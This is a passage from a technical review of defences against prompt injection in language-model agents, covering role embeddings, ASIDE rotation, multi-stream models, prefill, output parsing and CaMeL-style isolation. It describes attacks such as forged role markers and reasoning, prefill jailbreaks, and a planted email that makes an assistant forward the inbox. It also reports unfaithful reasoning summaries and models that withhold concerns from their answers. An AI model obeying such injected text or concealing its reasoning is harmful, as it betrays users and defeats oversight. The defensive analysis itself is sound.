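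When a model's reasoning is encrypted, customers lose the ability to check what the model does with their data. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) examined 629 runs in which attacks on reasoning agents had exposed protected values. In 20.8% of them, the value appeared only in the reasoning, where a monitor that reads just the answers would miss it. The paper recommends that privacy filters scan the reasoning as well. A company that uses a closed model can't follow this advice, because it can't read the encrypted reasoning or search it for planted instructions.

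Summaries are meant to make up for some of this, but they can mislead. Panfilov and colleagues compared a summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning about a geometry problem with the text they had recovered. In the summary, the model works steadily through the triangles towards a solution. In the recovered text, it recognises the problem from a known competition and states the correct answer before trying to solve it. Someone who read only the summary would think the model had derived the answer when it had probably remembered it.

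The researchers report finding a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, but they didn't measure how common they are. They also found GPT-5 reasoning so clipped and garbled that it was hard to follow, and they worry that a fluent summary would hide this. Luo and colleagues point out that a correct answer can come from sound or faulty reasoning, and users can't tell which without the trace.

Panfilov and colleagues think that, commercial interests aside, users should be able to read the full reasoning, because many customers would notice more problems than a small group of safety researchers would. One possible drawback, which they don't discuss, is that a company whose customers read every trace would be under pressure to train its models to reason more politely. OpenAI avoids such training because it can teach models to hide misbehaviour.

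They also suggest, as a compromise, that providers eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. The results on trace inversion offer some support for this. Once open models have caught up with a closed one, as R1 had with GPT-5.4 mini, competitors can learn roughly as much from the open models' reasoning as from the closed model's, so secrecy does little to prevent copying. The older model's reasoning might still contain harmful details, though, and the provider would need to filter those out before showing the reasoning to users.

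## Marking the source of each token inside the model

Checks on encrypted blocks protect reasoning on its way to the customer and back, but once all the text is in the prompt, the model still has to infer who wrote each part. In the standard design, the only reliable evidence is the special tokens at the start and end of each message. The tokens in between have the same input vectors whoever wrote them, because each vector depends only on the token id.

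The source of every token is already available to the server, and several research groups have built this information into the model's input, where typed text can't change it.

This kind of label is harder to forge than a marker, but the model still has to learn to respect it. The NCSC essay on SQL injection mentions ARM processors that tag memory and enforce the tags by blocking any access that doesn't match. Nothing in a language model enforces a label this way.

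### Training alone

The simplest approach changes only the training data. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from outside sources. They trained models on examples in which these levels conflicted and the response followed the higher one.

A model that does well after such training may have learned to check roles, or it may have learned to distrust certain phrases wherever they appear. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They trained GPT-3.5 on their own data in the style of the instruction hierarchy. Each test prompt had a system message instructing the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They then added, either to the user's message or to the system message, a sentence telling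 the model to ignore that restriction.

| Model | Refusals, sentence in the user's message | Refusals, sentence in the system message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the training | 100% | 74% |
| After the training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The sentence had some effect on the original model when it came from the system. The trained model refused almost every time in both cases, so on this test it had become less sensitive to roles. The test covered only one model and about 50 prompts, but a normal benchmark would not have shown the problem because it puts attacks only in the user's message.

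StruQ (structured queries) puts reserved separators between instructions and data, deletes those separators from outside text, and trains the model to ignore instructions injected into the data. Another group, Wu and colleagues, trained Llama-2-13B this way. The model resisted 99% of attacks placed at the end of the data, but only 83% when the injected text also appeared at the beginning.

A successor called SecAlign trains the model to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, instead put a few special tokens before the input. They report protection comparable to training. Developers can leave the tokens out when security matters less.

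None of these methods gives the model new information about an individual word. StruQ's separators mark only the edges of the data, and DefensiveTokens don't mark even those. To know the source of a word halfway through a long web page, the model must have kept track of the last boundary. Zhan and colleagues suggest running their test, which uses identical text with different token ids, on StruQ and SecAlign models to see whether the training removed the authority of special tokens or only the model's response to familiar wording.

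Wang and colleagues also showed that a model can easily learn the wrong rule. They trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's message could be either a task or data for the system's task. Swapping the system and user text hardly changed the model's answers, because the model was following whichever text looked like a familiar kind of task.

Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed this, but the new model relied on how close text was to the start of the prompt. Adding a general sentence such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction reduced its accuracy on one attack from 100% to below 50%. Inserting empty tokens had a similar effect. The researchers could patch this shortcut too, but they expected to find others.

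### A vector for each role

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, gave the model a role label with every token. The server sends two numbers for each token, its id and its role, and the model adds the corresponding vectors:

input vector = token vector[id] + role vector[role]

During instruction tuning, the model learns one vector for each of four roles: system, user, data and model output. In Llama-3-8B, whose vectors contain 4,096 numbers, this adds only 16,384 parameters to about eight billion.

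The researchers trained versions of Llama-2-13B with and without role vectors, using either plain-text labels or special separators between the parts of the prompt. The table shows the average share of attacks each version resisted across 17 kinds of injection.

| Training data | Plain labels | Plain labels and role vectors | Separators | Separators and role vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
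| Harmless examples only | 24.8% | 24.5% | 24.8% | 51.0% |
| Half of the examples with data contain injections | 90.0% | 94.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

In the first row, role vectors and separators each did nothing on their own, but together they doubled the model's resistance. This is odd, because separators should be redundant if the role vectors already identify the source of every token. Perhaps separators help the model learn what the new vectors mean during a short period of training. Wu and colleagues recommend using both but don't explain the result.

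Another of their tests suggests that the labels account for only part of the benefit. They took trained Llama-3-8B models and deliberately gave the data the user's role vector. On a simple injection, the model with the most basic training had resisted 64% of attacks without role vectors and 82% with them. With the wrong label on the data, it still resisted 76%. A second model also kept over half its improvement. A third, trained on examples of injections, did worse with the wrong label than it had without role vectors.

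The method did little harm to the models' general ability. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of answers, role vectors changed the Llama-2-13B scores by less than two points and raised one Llama-3-8B score by about four.

### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, also change the input vector, but they rotate it instead of adding to it. Instructions keep their usual vectors. For data, the model takes the numbers in each vector two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

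(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

Suppose a model used vectors of two numbers, and "delete" had the vector (3, 1). The word might appear in the user's instruction or in an email the model has to summarise. In the role-vector design, suppose the user's role vector is (0, 1) and the data's is (1, 0).

| Design | "delete" in the user's instruction | "delete" in the email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
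| Role vectors | (3, 2) | (4, 1) |
| ASIDE | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

In the standard design, the model starts with the same vector in both cases and must use the surrounding text to tell them apart. The other two designs start with different vectors. With ASIDE, the two vectors have the same length and are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. An attacker who writes the email can choose its words but can't prevent the rotation.

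ASIDE adds no parameters because the rotation is fixed. Its developers didn't repeat pretraining, but instruction-tuned existing models on about 52,000 ordinary examples, which took at most three hours per model on eight H100 graphics processors. The main practical requirement is software that sends a role with each piece of text.

To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, Zverev and colleagues put an unrelated instruction in one or the other. A model scores well if it follows the unrelated instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. Their standard models also had special separators and a prompt explaining which part was which.

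| Model | Standard | Role vectors | ASIDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

ASIDE also did best on the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but the claim that it does this without loss of performance is a bit generous. The rate at which models carried out instructions they should follow fell from 70% to 63% for Llama 3.1 and from 45% to 25% for Mistral. The researchers think the Mistral result reflects a brittle test, because Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose slightly. The other models' AlpacaEval scores rose or fell by less than three points.

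ASIDE lowered the average success rate of instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages from 14.7% to 4.9% across six models. On the attacks used to test StruQ, the average fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but a few models accounted for most of the drop. The rate for Qwen3 fell from 47% to 8%, although results for its standard version varied greatly between training runs. The rate for Llama 3.1 fell only from 43% to 41%.

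There is good evidence that the rotation itself matters. When the researchers used the unrotated vectors for an instruction injected into the data, the model carried it out nearly twice as often. The test is cleaner than most in this area because the text stayed the same.

The same study casts doubt on role vectors. Both groups trained Llama 2 13B on versions of the same harmless dataset and tried the same four attacks. Wu and colleagues found that role vectors raised resistance from 51% to 66%, while Zverev and colleagues found that they raised it only from 54.7% to 55.8%. The prompts and training settings differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but a gain that disappears under such small changes is unreliable. Zverev and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could identify each token's role perfectly from the first layer in both designs. In the later layers, role vectors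 lost most of that advantage over a standard model, while ASIDE kept more of it.

### Gaps in the position numbers

Language models also receive each token's position, normally counted from the start of the prompt. Wang and colleagues separated the system message from the user's by skipping d positions between them. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token is at k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. With d = 512 and a system message ending at position 8, the user's message starts at 521. Positions within each message still increase by one per token.

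The researchers tested the method on attacks meant to extract a password prompt or make the model grant access. The table gives the share of these attacks that Llama-3-8B handled correctly after the first round of training, before they added swapped examples.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training with a gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gandalf summarisation | 90% | 85% |
| Gandalf "ignore" | 86% | 94% |
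| TensorTrust extraction | 33% | 62% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33% | 37% |

Adding the swapped examples without any gap did better than the gap alone on all or nearly all of the attacks, reaching 96% on extraction and 72% on hijacking. So better training data helped more than the gap here, though combining the two helped further when the system message began with irrelevant sentences. The gap lowered accuracy on harmless password checks by one or two points. Training took little compute because the researchers adjusted only a small part of the model.

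A gap shows that the source has changed but doesn't identify the new source. This is enough for two roles in a fixed order, the only case Wang and colleagues tested. An agent's prompt might switch between reasoning, tool calls and web pages dozens of times, so the model would have to count the gaps or learn a different gap for each role.

### Two vocabularies

Developers could also give trusted and untrusted text entirely different token ids. In October 2024, Cefalu, McHugh and Heichman received a US patent titled *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input*, which is assigned to the company Preamble. The abstract of a patent with the same title describes "incompatible token sets" for trusted and untrusted instructions. The system also tries to remove untrusted instructions before the model receives the input.

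If trusted and untrusted text used separate sets of token ids, "delete" might have one id when the user writes it and another when it comes from a web page. The model would look up a separate learned vector for each id. Text on the web page could not produce any id from the trusted set, including the ids for the markers.

A full second set of token ids would make the vocabulary much larger, giving gpt-oss about 400,000 ids instead of 201,088. The model would also have to learn that both versions of a word mean the same thing, and Zverev and colleagues point out that ordinary web text isn't labeled for this. Their rotation in effect provides a second vocabulary without storing a second set of vectors, because it calculates each token's data vector from the one the model already has.

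### Separate streams

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each role its own sequence of text. At every step, the model reads one token from each input stream and writes one in each output stream, leaving a blank when a stream has no text at that step, so the model can reason while the user is still typing. Each stream has a learned vector, much like a role vector, and its own position numbering, which starts at zero.

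A rule called an attention mask controls which earlier tokens the model can use. For a token at step t in any stream:

it can use a token at step τ in any stream if τ < t

The researchers trained two small models on the same examples, once as a single stream and once with separate streams for the system, user and assistant. Neither version was trained to resist attacks. The table gives attack success rates.

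| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction injected into data | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| TensorTrust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

These reductions are large, but the starting point was weak. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, the same family of injections succeeded 60% of the time against the standard Qwen2.5-7B model, and ASIDE lowered that to 35%. The set-ups aren't identical, so this doesn't prove that rotation is better, but streams clearly aren't much better than far simpler designs. The attack was also always placed in the user's stream, so the test didn't cover text on a web page disguised as the user's.

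Separate streams didn't seem to make the models less capable. In other experiments with Qwen3, accuracy fell by about a point on school mathematics problems and rose by about three on harder ones. Data and software are probably bigger obstacles. Conversations in which people and models write simultaneously are scarce, so Su and colleagues had other language models create them. Anyone serving such a model would also need to replace the usual chat format.

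### Forged markers and attackers who adapt

Edelman and colleagues object that the papers on role vectors, position gaps and streams didn't test forged special tokens. The omission is serious because forged markers made many of the attacks on agents so effective. The papers did test some forged turns, but with plain labels such as "Response:" and "Instruction:".

Edelman and colleagues don't name ASIDE, but the forged turns used to test it also had plain labels. Judging from the published averages, when the forgery came at the end of the data, ASIDE resisted about 97% of these attacks on Qwen3 8B, 15% on Llama 3.1 8B and 9% on Llama 2 7B. It resisted more than the standard model in every case, but more than 90% of the forged turns still worked on Llama 2 7B, even though every word in them had the data rotation.

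Special tokens might create a further problem, because all of them had the unrotated instruction vectors during ASIDE's training. If a developer implemented this as a rule about token ids, a marker typed into a web page could become a real special token and escape the rotation. It would be safer to assign roles according to where the text came from, and to keep the tokenizer defence as well by tokenizing outside text without searching for markers.

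The other objection is that attackers may adapt after seeing the defence. Zhan and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, as evidence that recent defences often fail against such attackers. Most tests of the designs here used fixed sets of prompts, and many counted an attack as successful if it got the model to print a single word.

Wu and colleagues ran one adaptive injection test, in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote an injection to make it more effective. Role vectors raised resistance from 40% to 57% in one model, from 13% to 35% in another and from 65% to 70% in the third, so the attacker still succeeded in at least 30% of cases. Against adaptive jailbreaks, the models with role vectors gave safe responses only 2% to 4% of the time. The researchers hadn't expected better, because none of their training data was meant to defend against jailbreaks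 and adversarial text can target the model directly.

Zhan and colleagues found ordinary tokens that acted like special ones because their vectors were similar. An attacker who knows the vectors of a model that uses ASIDE could likewise look for a token whose vector, after the rotation, resembles that of a trusted token. Good matches may be rare in vectors with thousands of numbers, but it would be worth searching for them before relying on the design.

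### Labels for private reasoning

These designs were mainly meant to separate instructions from data, but extending them to reasoning looks fairly easy in principle. Wu and colleagues already have a role for the model's output, so reasoning would need one more vector. Zverev and colleagues suggest using further rotations for further roles. In the two-number example, rotating the vector for "delete" by 180 degrees would give (−3, −1) as its reasoning version. A design with separate streams can include one for thinking.

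The server can assign this label reliably because it tracks which tokens the model generated. If a web page contains a passage that imitates the model's reasoning, every token in the passage will have the data label. Models lacked this information when forged reasoning fooled them. But the benchmarks in these papers don't include forged reasoning. Style had a strong effect in Ye and colleagues' experiments, so a model might still respond to the style and ignore the label. It would probably need training examples in which style and label conflict.

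Separating reasoning from the answer is harder in a single stream. The server would have to switch labels based on the channel markers the model writes, so if the model omitted a marker, the server would mislabel the tokens that follow, just as a parser would. With separate streams, the software can show users the answer stream and withhold the thinking stream without looking for markers.

The label also shows only who wrote the tokens. If a model copies an instruction from a web page into its reasoning, the copy is correctly labelled as the model's own, and the model may trust it more than the original. A replayed block of encrypted reasoning would also get the reasoning label, unless the server had already rejected it for coming from another conversation.

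None of these labels keeps reasoning secret. In Su and colleagues' design, the answer stream has access to everything earlier in the thinking stream, so the model can repeat its reasoning in the answer. Su and colleagues leave one-way and partly isolated streams to future work. Such streams might protect instructions from data, but an answer generated without access to the reasoning would not benefit from it.

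More streams may also mean more private material. Su and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with eight internal streams and tested it on everyday situations that gave cause for worry, such as a medical problem. In 44% of cases, the model raised a relevant concern internally but didn't mention it in its answer, compared with 6% for the original model. These hidden concerns are useful to someone monitoring the model, but they also mean a leak would expose more.

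## Enforcing the separation in software around the model

A role label inside the model helps only if the model has learned to follow it. The programs around the model control what goes into the prompt, where the output goes and which actions happen, so they can enforce some rules even when the model is wrong about who wrote what.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains one such design using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker who wrote that email could include a forged user message, complete with markers, telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox.

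### What enters the prompt

The user's request and the email start out as separate pieces of data, and OpenAI's library for Harmony keeps them separate until the last step. A programmer creates message objects, each with a role and some content, and the library turns the list of messages directly into token ids. DeepSeek's reference code for its V4 models instead returns the prompt as one string with the markers written as text, so they look the same as any that the attacker typed.

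A renderer that produces token ids can protect a prompt the way bound parameters protect a database query, provided it encodes the contents of each message as ordinary text. Any markers an attacker includes then reach the model as plain characters. But the renderer doesn't change wording or style, and Edelman and colleagues fooled most of the models they tested using forgeries made of ordinary tokens. The renderer also depends on the application to keep text from different sources separate. If a programmer pastes an email into the user's message, the renderer will label the email as the user's.

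Applications also have to decide what to do with earlier reasoning that a client sends back. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the API ignores this reasoning in conversations without tools, but in conversations with tools the client must return all of it as readable text or the request fails. In 2025 DeepSeek rejected any request that contained a reasoning field. It presumably relaxed the rule because its models now reason between tool calls and need that reasoning in order to continue.

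DeepSeek's reasoning field is plain text without a signature, so whoever fills it in can make up the model's past reasoning. This is acceptable if the developer's server fills in the field from its own records, but dangerous if the server forwards whatever message list a user's browser sends. The server should accept only the user's new text and discard any reasoning sent with it. This prevents a dishonest user from planting reasoning in the field, but it doesn't stop someone from imitating the model's reasoning in an email the model reads.

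### Client-written openings

With some models, a client can write the beginning of the assistant's reply and have the model continue it. This is called prefill. In 2025 Anthropic recommended it for skipping introductions, getting output in a format such as JSON, and keeping a character consistent in role-play, though it didn't work with extended thinking. Prefill also puts words the model never wrote under a genuine assistant label. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that attacks that use prefill were consistently effective against all the major open-weight models of the time.

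Claude Mythos Preview and Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject a request that ends with a partly written assistant message, known as a prefill. Earlier Claude models still accept one. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* attributes the change to newer models following instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary.

That explains why customers can manage without prefill, but not why Anthropic would remove it. The same guide says people used prefill to get around unnecessary refusals, and it would probably get around necessary ones too. Safety was therefore probably part of the reason, though the guide doesn't say so.

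Other companies handle prefill differently. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers it as a beta feature and lets the client write the reasoning as well as the start of the answer. Huawei Cloud documents prefill for its hosted models, and LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists Mistral as accepting it. SiliconFlow, another host, allows it for models that don't reason and for Qwen3 with reasoning turned off, but not for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI doesn't continue a client's assistant message, according to an unofficial reply in the forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*.

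To detect a request that ends with an assistant message, software only has to look at the role of the last message. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn, a developer who uses Claude through the data company Databricks, reports that any such request fails with an error requiring the conversation to end with a user message.

Refusing prefill protects only the reply in progress. Clients can still insert complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation, a technique Anthropic describes as less powerful than prefill in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic's automated auditor inserted harmful turns written as if by the model, Opus 4.6 was only slightly less vulnerable to them than Opus 4.5.

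Anthropic now suggests that customers who want to resume an interrupted reply quote the unfinished text in a new user message. This labels the text accurately, since the client supplied it. None of this affects the attacker in the example, who controls only an email.

### From tokens to the screen

Once the model starts writing, the software has to separate its reasoning from its tool calls and its answer. OpenAI's library does this from the token ids, whereas DeepSeek's reference parser for V4 works on the finished text. The difference matters if the email contains the characters of a closing reasoning tag and the model quotes them in its reasoning. A parser that searches the text would end the reasoning there and show the user the rest, but one that checks ids would still treat what follows as reasoning, as long as the model spelled out the tag in ordinary tokens. If the model writes the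 real token by mistake, as GPT-4 did in the bug Carlini found, the parser can't distinguish it from an intended one.

Developers can't always choose whether their own software or the provider separates the reasoning from the answer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, Google Cloud returns the reasoning, the closing tag and the answer in one text field, so the customer's software has to find the tag. For gpt-oss, Google Cloud separates the reasoning from the answer and returns them in two fields.

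Software can also prevent the model from writing an invalid header in the first place. Before each token, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained generation, the software sets the probability to zero for every token that would break a given grammar, and then picks from the rest. A grammar for Harmony headers could allow five combinations:

```
analysis                            private reasoning
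analysis, to a built-in tool        tool call
commentary                          notice to the user
commentary, to a listed function    tool call
final                               answer
```

Enforcing the grammar would prevent the error that broke one gpt-oss agent, where the model called a developer's own functions on the analysis channel. It can't ensure that the text fits the header, so a model could still write its private reasoning under a "final" header.

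Constraints can also change what the model does. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking off, may skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also requested JSON. When a developer forces a tool call on a Claude model that allows it, the reply begins with the call and contains no thinking. A badly designed header grammar could also leave the model nowhere to reason.

If the output is still invalid, the safest response is to show nothing. DeepSeek's JSON mode comes close to this by replacing anything that isn't valid JSON with spaces. The developer may then receive a message that looks empty, with a status indicating that the model finished normally, so software that checks only the status will miss the problem. Withholding invalid output also conflicts with streaming, because half the reply may be on the user's screen before the error appears. To prevent this, the software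 has to hold each message until it is complete, which makes users wait longer. Even then, checking the format doesn't stop a correctly formatted reply that contains a secret.

Hiding reasoning on the screen doesn't remove it from the logs. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, the documentation for a program that serves open models, describes a setting that stops streaming the reasoning but leaves the reasoning field in the response. An application that saves whole responses would save the reasoning too. Another setting merges the reasoning and the answer into one field, which makes the reasoning hard to remove later. DeepSeek requires clients to send readable reasoning back in tool conversations, so they have to store it.

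Listing the fields that may go into a log or a shared transcript is safer than listing the ones to remove, because a provider may add a new field at any time. With closed models, such a list also keeps out encrypted reasoning blocks, from which Panfilov and colleagues recovered passwords and API keys. It doesn't keep out a secret that the model has repeated in its answer.

Developers sometimes expose reasoning only to show that a long task is making progress. Several recent Claude models write short notes for the person watching, which Anthropic returns as thinking blocks. Under the ordinary summary setting, developers can't tell these notes from summaries of reasoning. A newer beta setting returns text for the notes but leaves the reasoning blocks empty, so software can safely display any text it finds in a thinking block.

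### A planner that never reads the email

Even if all of these checks work perfectly, the assistant could still forward the inbox, because a model that treats the forged message as genuine will make a valid tool call in the right channel. The remaining option is to limit what the model can do when it makes this mistake.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the quarantined model's output in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can have the controller display the text without reading it itself.

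The controller can pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if the answer must come from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it does. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats its purpose.

It also doesn't fully protect the request about Bob. The attacker can't make the privileged model forward the inbox, but the quarantined model looks up Bob's address, and the email can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then send the attacker the message meant for Bob. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it.

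In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, having seen only the user's request. For the reminder, the program would look roughly like this:

```
email   = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Which address is Bob's?", email, type=Address)
send(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", text="A reminder that we meet tomorrow.")
```

A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values depends on their sources too, so an address taken from an untrusted email is also untrusted.

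| Value | Who determines it | Trusted? | What the attacker can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| email | The sender | No | Everything |
| address | The quarantined model, from the email | No | Which address it is |
| subject and text | The planner, from the user's request | Yes | Nothing |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. In Willison's example, the assistant may always read the latest email, but it may send one without the user's approval only if the recipient is trusted. The forged order to forward the inbox has no effect because the program contains no such step. If the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, the interpreter stops at the last line and prompts the user for approval.

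It will often stop for Bob's real address too, since that came from the same email, unless the user's settings already list him as a trusted contact. Someone has to write and maintain those settings, and people who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Willison was otherwise enthusiastic, but he was nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

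CaMeL also helps with confidentiality. The planner never receives the email, so nothing from the email can appear in the planner's private reasoning or in the records of the company that runs it. The quarantined model has a simpler task and can be smaller, perhaps small enough to run on the user's own computer.

### How strong the guarantee is

Security researchers call the ideal property noninterference, which means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted data, everything marked as trusted should come out the same, apart from the normal randomness of a model's output. Garby and colleagues' *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents, proves a noninterference theorem for it, and uses it to write a CaMeL-style email assistant. An injected prompt can't change the subject or body of the assistant's message.

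CaMeL's own interpreter doesn't fully meet this standard. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, discusses two gaps that Garby and colleagues found. One is that CaMeL leaks information when it retries a failed plan. The other concerns assignments that never run, as could happen in this program:

```
warn_user = False
if ask_quarantined("Is this email suspicious?", email, type=YesNo):
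    warn_user = True
```

If the attacker's email gets the quarantined model to answer no, the last line doesn't run and `warn_user` stays false. The interpreter may still label `warn_user` as trusted because the planner wrote that value, even though the attacker in effect chose it. Better label tracking could fix this.

Another limit is built into the design of the multi-agent version, which lets untrusted data determine which of the planner's branches runs. If the plan is to send a cancellation when an email says the meeting is off and a reminder otherwise, the email's author can choose which message goes out but can't add a third option.

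*The Framing Gap* (2026) compared this kind of isolation with weaker defences on Llama-3.1-8B, using web pages written to make an agent leak a secret. Neither putting the page in a separate role nor SecAlign training stopped reworded injections. With CaMeL-style isolation, none of the 210 attacks succeeded, because the model that read the page had no access to the secret and couldn't leak it even if it was fooled.

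The agent also kept 90% of its usefulness, but that figure is based on only ten harmless pages, nine of which it summarised adequately. The test suited CaMeL because the plan didn't depend on what the page said. *The Framing Gap* notes that CaMeL's own results show substantially larger losses on tasks where the plan does depend on the content. One example is an assistant told to carry out the to-do list in an attached file, since the planner isn't allowed to read the list.

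An agent that operates a computer through its screen has the same difficulty at almost every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a variant in which the planner writes one line at a time and stores the results in variables, instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. It also cautions that having two models doesn't by itself protect the data passing between them; the labels and policies do that. Some loss of flexibility is deliberate in all such designs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose patterns work by preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

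CaMeL does not make the models less likely to mistake injected text for the user's instructions. In the example, the quarantined model may still treat the order to forward the inbox as the user's, but it can return only an address. If the user had asked for a summary of the email, the same mistake could produce a false summary, and the interpreter would display it. The planner also receives everything in the user's request as trusted text, including any forged reasoning the user types or pastes there, as in the jailbreaks by Ye and colleagues.

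### A separate model to write the answer

The same idea could keep private reasoning out of answers. One model would reason and fill in a short record. Ordinary software would check the record, and a second model that sees only the record would write the answer.

Suppose a colleague asks an assistant whether its owner is free on Thursday. One model reads the calendar, finds a hospital appointment, and fills in two fields with "not free" and "Friday at ten". A second model receives only those fields and writes a polite reply. The software treats everything from the first model as private and everything from the second as public. Neither model has to mark which text is private, so a missing tag can't expose the reasoning. The second model can't mention the hospital because it never received that information.

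The record is still a way out. If it has a free-text field for the reason, the first model could write "hospital appointment" in it, or copy in an instruction from a malicious calendar entry. The second model might follow such an instruction, so it shouldn't have any tools. Fixed choices are safer, but they also carry information:

maximum leak per record = log₂(number of permitted records)

With three possible decisions and ten time slots, there are 30 permitted records, so each can reveal up to about 4.9 bits, which is enough for a yes-or-no secret. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, Qwen3 32B's refusals were evidence of a diagnosis, and a field containing "declined" could reveal the same information. The time the first model takes would also remain visible unless the software hid it.

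This would work better for scheduling appointments than for mathematics. A useful answer to a hard problem contains much of the working, so the approved record would have to be long and mostly free text, and little of the reasoning would stay private.

Anthropic uses a second model to summarise Claude's reasoning, and the original model never receives the summary. But the summariser reads all of the reasoning, and the original model still writes the answer. Green and colleagues came closer to separation in *Leaky Thoughts* by having another model edit private details out of the reasoning, but some models then took the details from the prompt. A separate writer would therefore have to see neither the original prompt nor the reasoning. Neither arrangement includes a writer that sees only approved fields, so neither shows how much such a writer would leak or how much worse its answers would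 be.
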